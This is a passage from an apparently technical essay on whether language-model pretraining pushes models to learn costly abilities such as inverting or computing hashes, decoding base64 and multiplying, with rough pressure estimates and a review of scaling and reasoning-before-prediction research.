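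Predicting random tokens did more damage than reading them in 99.6% of 19,531 test passages. For plausible words, reading did more damage than predicting in 95% of passages, so dropping the loss on them didn't help. Marking them as unreliable in the input undid about 40% of the damage. A digest is more like the random tokens, because a model can easily recognise it and learn not to rely on it. It should also do less harm than random tokens did, because it doesn't replace a word that the sentence needed.

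Random tokens can help when a model is trained on the same text many times. In experiments with artificial text, *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) found that replacing tokens with random ones raised the final loss when the text had low entropy and lowered it when the entropy was high.

### What each ability would save

The pressure to learn an ability can be measured as the share of tokens it affects multiplied by the bits it would save on each. The table gives rough figures for four abilities, in millionths of a bit per token, averaged over the whole corpus. The last column shows how many extra parameters would save the same number of bits in a model the size of Chinchilla.

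| Ability | How often it applies | Bits saved | Pressure | Equivalent parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting a hash | One pair per 480 million tokens (assumed) | 40 per phrase (assumed) | 0.08 | 140,000 |
| Computing a hash forwards | One pair per 23 million tokens (assumed) | 160 per digest (assumed) | 7 | 12 million |
| Decoding base64 | One token in 100,000 (assumed) | 10 per token (assumed) | 100 | 170 million |
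| Multiplying | 4.7% of tokens are digits (measured); one digit in 1,000 belongs to a product (assumed) | 3.3 per digit (assumed) | 160 | 270 million |

The first two frequencies come from the earlier estimate for the Pile. The saving is 40 bits if every plaintext is a random four-word phrase, and 160 bits is the length of a SHA-1 digest.

Base64 encodes three letters as four characters. A model that recognises base64 but cannot decode it has a loss of 24 bits on those four characters. If English text carries about 1 bit per letter, decoding reduces the loss to about 3 bits. At two characters per token, that is a reduction of about 10 bits per token. No published count gives the share of base64 tokens that contain readable text, so one in 100,000 is a guess.

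The share of digits comes from *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), which measured it in English web text with a tokenizer that splits every number into single digits. The share in mathematical text was 14.9%. The 3.3-bit saving assumes that the model would otherwise treat the digits of a product as random. If every digit on the English web belonged to a product, the pressure would be about 0.16 bits per token, a thousand times the figure in the table.

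The last column uses the Chinchilla scaling formula, under which adding a million parameters to a 70-billion-parameter model lowers the loss by about 0.6 millionths of a bit per token. If an ability needs more parameters than the table allows, using them for it would lower the loss less than using them for whatever a slightly larger model learns next.

Multiplication easily passes this test, since Deng and colleagues taught it to a model with 117 million parameters. The four small rules of base64 should pass too. Computing a hash needs few parameters if the model can reuse them, though fitting all the hash's rounds into one forward pass is hard. Nobody knows a practical method of any size for inverting a hash.

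If the Pile contains 10 to 70,000 hard pairs, the range given earlier, the pressure to invert hashes is between 0.001 millionths and 7 millionths of a bit per token. Even the higher figure is about a twentieth of the figure for multiplication.

These figures measure how much a complete ability would reduce the loss, but gradient descent needs partial progress to reduce it too. As far as anyone knows, partial progress toward inverting SHA-256 does not, so training does nothing to move a model that lacks the whole method toward learning it.

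### Do bounded learners ignore costly targets?

The experiments with random strings and random tokens are mostly consistent with Kulveit's claim that a predictor with limited resources won't use them on targets that take a very large amount of computation to work out. Models learn the character frequencies, which are easy to learn, and then stop improving on strings they rarely see.

The computation required is only one reason why models stop improving at predicting hash digests. Training on one digest raises the score of "a" in some position and training on the next raises the score of "7", so over many digests the changes cancel out. The amount of computation also can't explain why networks fail to learn large parities, or why GPT-4 failed at rare shift ciphers, since both take little computation. Models also memorise a random string if it repeats often enough, even though this doesn't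 help them predict any other text.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) focuses mainly on frequency. It treats language modelling as many separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. The model learns these skills in order of how much they lower the loss. If the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, so does the total loss. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that rereading the same corpus doesn't supply new rare skills, so the amount of unique text also limits what a model can learn.

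Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, added cost to this account. They suppose that an architecture can't compactly compute a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the skills. Such a skill may need more parameters and more examples, because the model has to approximate it with a large lookup table. If learning an ordinary skill lowers the loss on its tokens by $\Delta$, and learning one of the difficult skills lowers it by $\Delta'$, the loss that remains at unlimited size is

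$$L_\infty = L_0 - (1-\varepsilon)\Delta - \varepsilon\Delta',$$

where $L_0$ is the loss before the model learns anything. If $\Delta' = 0$, training never reduces the loss on the difficult skills, which matches a hash. A lookup table is useless for digests of random phrases, because new ones hardly ever match an entry.

The loss curves that Merrill and colleagues measured fit best with $\Delta' = \Delta$, which would mean that models eventually learn the difficult skills but need more examples. These curves are averages over ordinary text, so they can't rule out a few rare skills that models never learn, however long they train. But they suggest that most skills that are difficult for a transformer are not like hashes.

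### Text of middling difficulty

The better argument that training keeps putting pressure on a model is based on text that the model can't yet predict but a slightly larger one can. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such text in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters trained on up to 300 billion tokens. A typical token's loss stayed high, dropped within a fairly short part of training, and then stayed low. The total loss fell smoothly because different tokens' losses dropped at different times.

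Many tokens became predictable early in training, and fewer and fewer did so later, following a power law. The same pattern appeared when the researchers made the model larger instead of training it longer. Across the range of sizes they tested, larger models continued to make more tokens predictable.

Loss dropped first on tokens in books, papers and general web pages, and last on tokens in reasoning problems and code. It also dropped later on tokens that depended on more than 256 earlier tokens than on those that depended on only a few.

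In a controlled test, the team trained a small transformer to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23 and write only the answer. The expressions ranged in difficulty from level 1 to level 10, and the model learned the shortest first and the longest last. Each level was only slightly harder than the one before, which gave the model a next step to learn.

However, late learning doesn't always mean harder inference. Loss on rare tokens also dropped late, and a rare surname may just need more memory. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the skill model usually treats skills as independent, although many build on one another. If so, learning one skill could make others easier to learn, which would strengthen the case.

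Merrill and colleagues provide some evidence that extra computing power helps a model predict ordinary text. They replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter transformer with recurrent layers, which can follow some step-by-step changes that attention can't. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens. The recurrent layers could have helped in other ways, so the result doesn't show that the hybrid was doing more inference.

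Wang and colleagues also sped up training by giving more weight to samples with many tokens that were about to become predictable. The loss on test text fell 11% faster. Training this way gives moderately difficult text more influence on the model and reduces the influence of text that is far too hard.

### Reasoning before each prediction

All these savings assume that the model has one pass per token. Several recent methods instead let it write out its reasoning before it predicts a token. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. For each chosen position in a text, the model wrote eight chains of reasoning, each ending in a prediction. A prediction that matched the text earned a reward of 1, and any other earned 0.

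The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, using 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions. A smaller model picked out the positions where the next token was uncertain. On the hardest of three sets of test positions, the trained model predicted 23.8% of tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the original model without reasoning. On the easiest set, the figures were 45.1% and 41.6%. The original model scored below 4% when told to reason before predicting, so it had to learn how to use reasoning for this task.

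These gains are modest for the amount of computation. If two words are equally likely, loss rewards a model for giving each a probability of 1/2, but the accuracy-based reward does not. The filter also doesn't separate tokens that are hard to predict because information is missing from those that need more computation, so it would select the characters of a digest as readily as the digits of a product.

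*RLP* (2025) still bases its reward on loss. It rewards a chain of reasoning by how much the reasoning raises the log-probability of the true token, so raising the probability from 1/8 without reasoning to 1/2 with it would give a reward of 2 bits. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict a whole segment instead of one token. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) first trains a model on text with thoughts already inserted, then uses reinforcement learning to improve those thoughts.

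Other methods keep the extra steps hidden. *LoopRPT* (2026) trains models that run the same layers several times before each prediction, while *Thinking into the Future* (2026) adds hidden tokens at selected positions.

Like any scratchpad, these extra steps help with computations that are feasible but too long for one pass, such as computing a hash from its input. They don't supply missing information or make a one-way function practical to invert.

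The choice of reward doesn't change this. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that rewarding the probability of the right answer teaches nothing if that probability starts near zero. A reward based on the logarithm of the probability still counts small improvements. But to raise the probability of a four-word phrase from $2^{-40}$ to $2^{-30}$ after reading its digest, a model would have to rule out 99.9% of the 1.1 trillion candidates. If it wrote one token for each of the roughly 4,000 steps in a hash, checking every candidate would take about 4,500 trillion tokens, 300 times the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.
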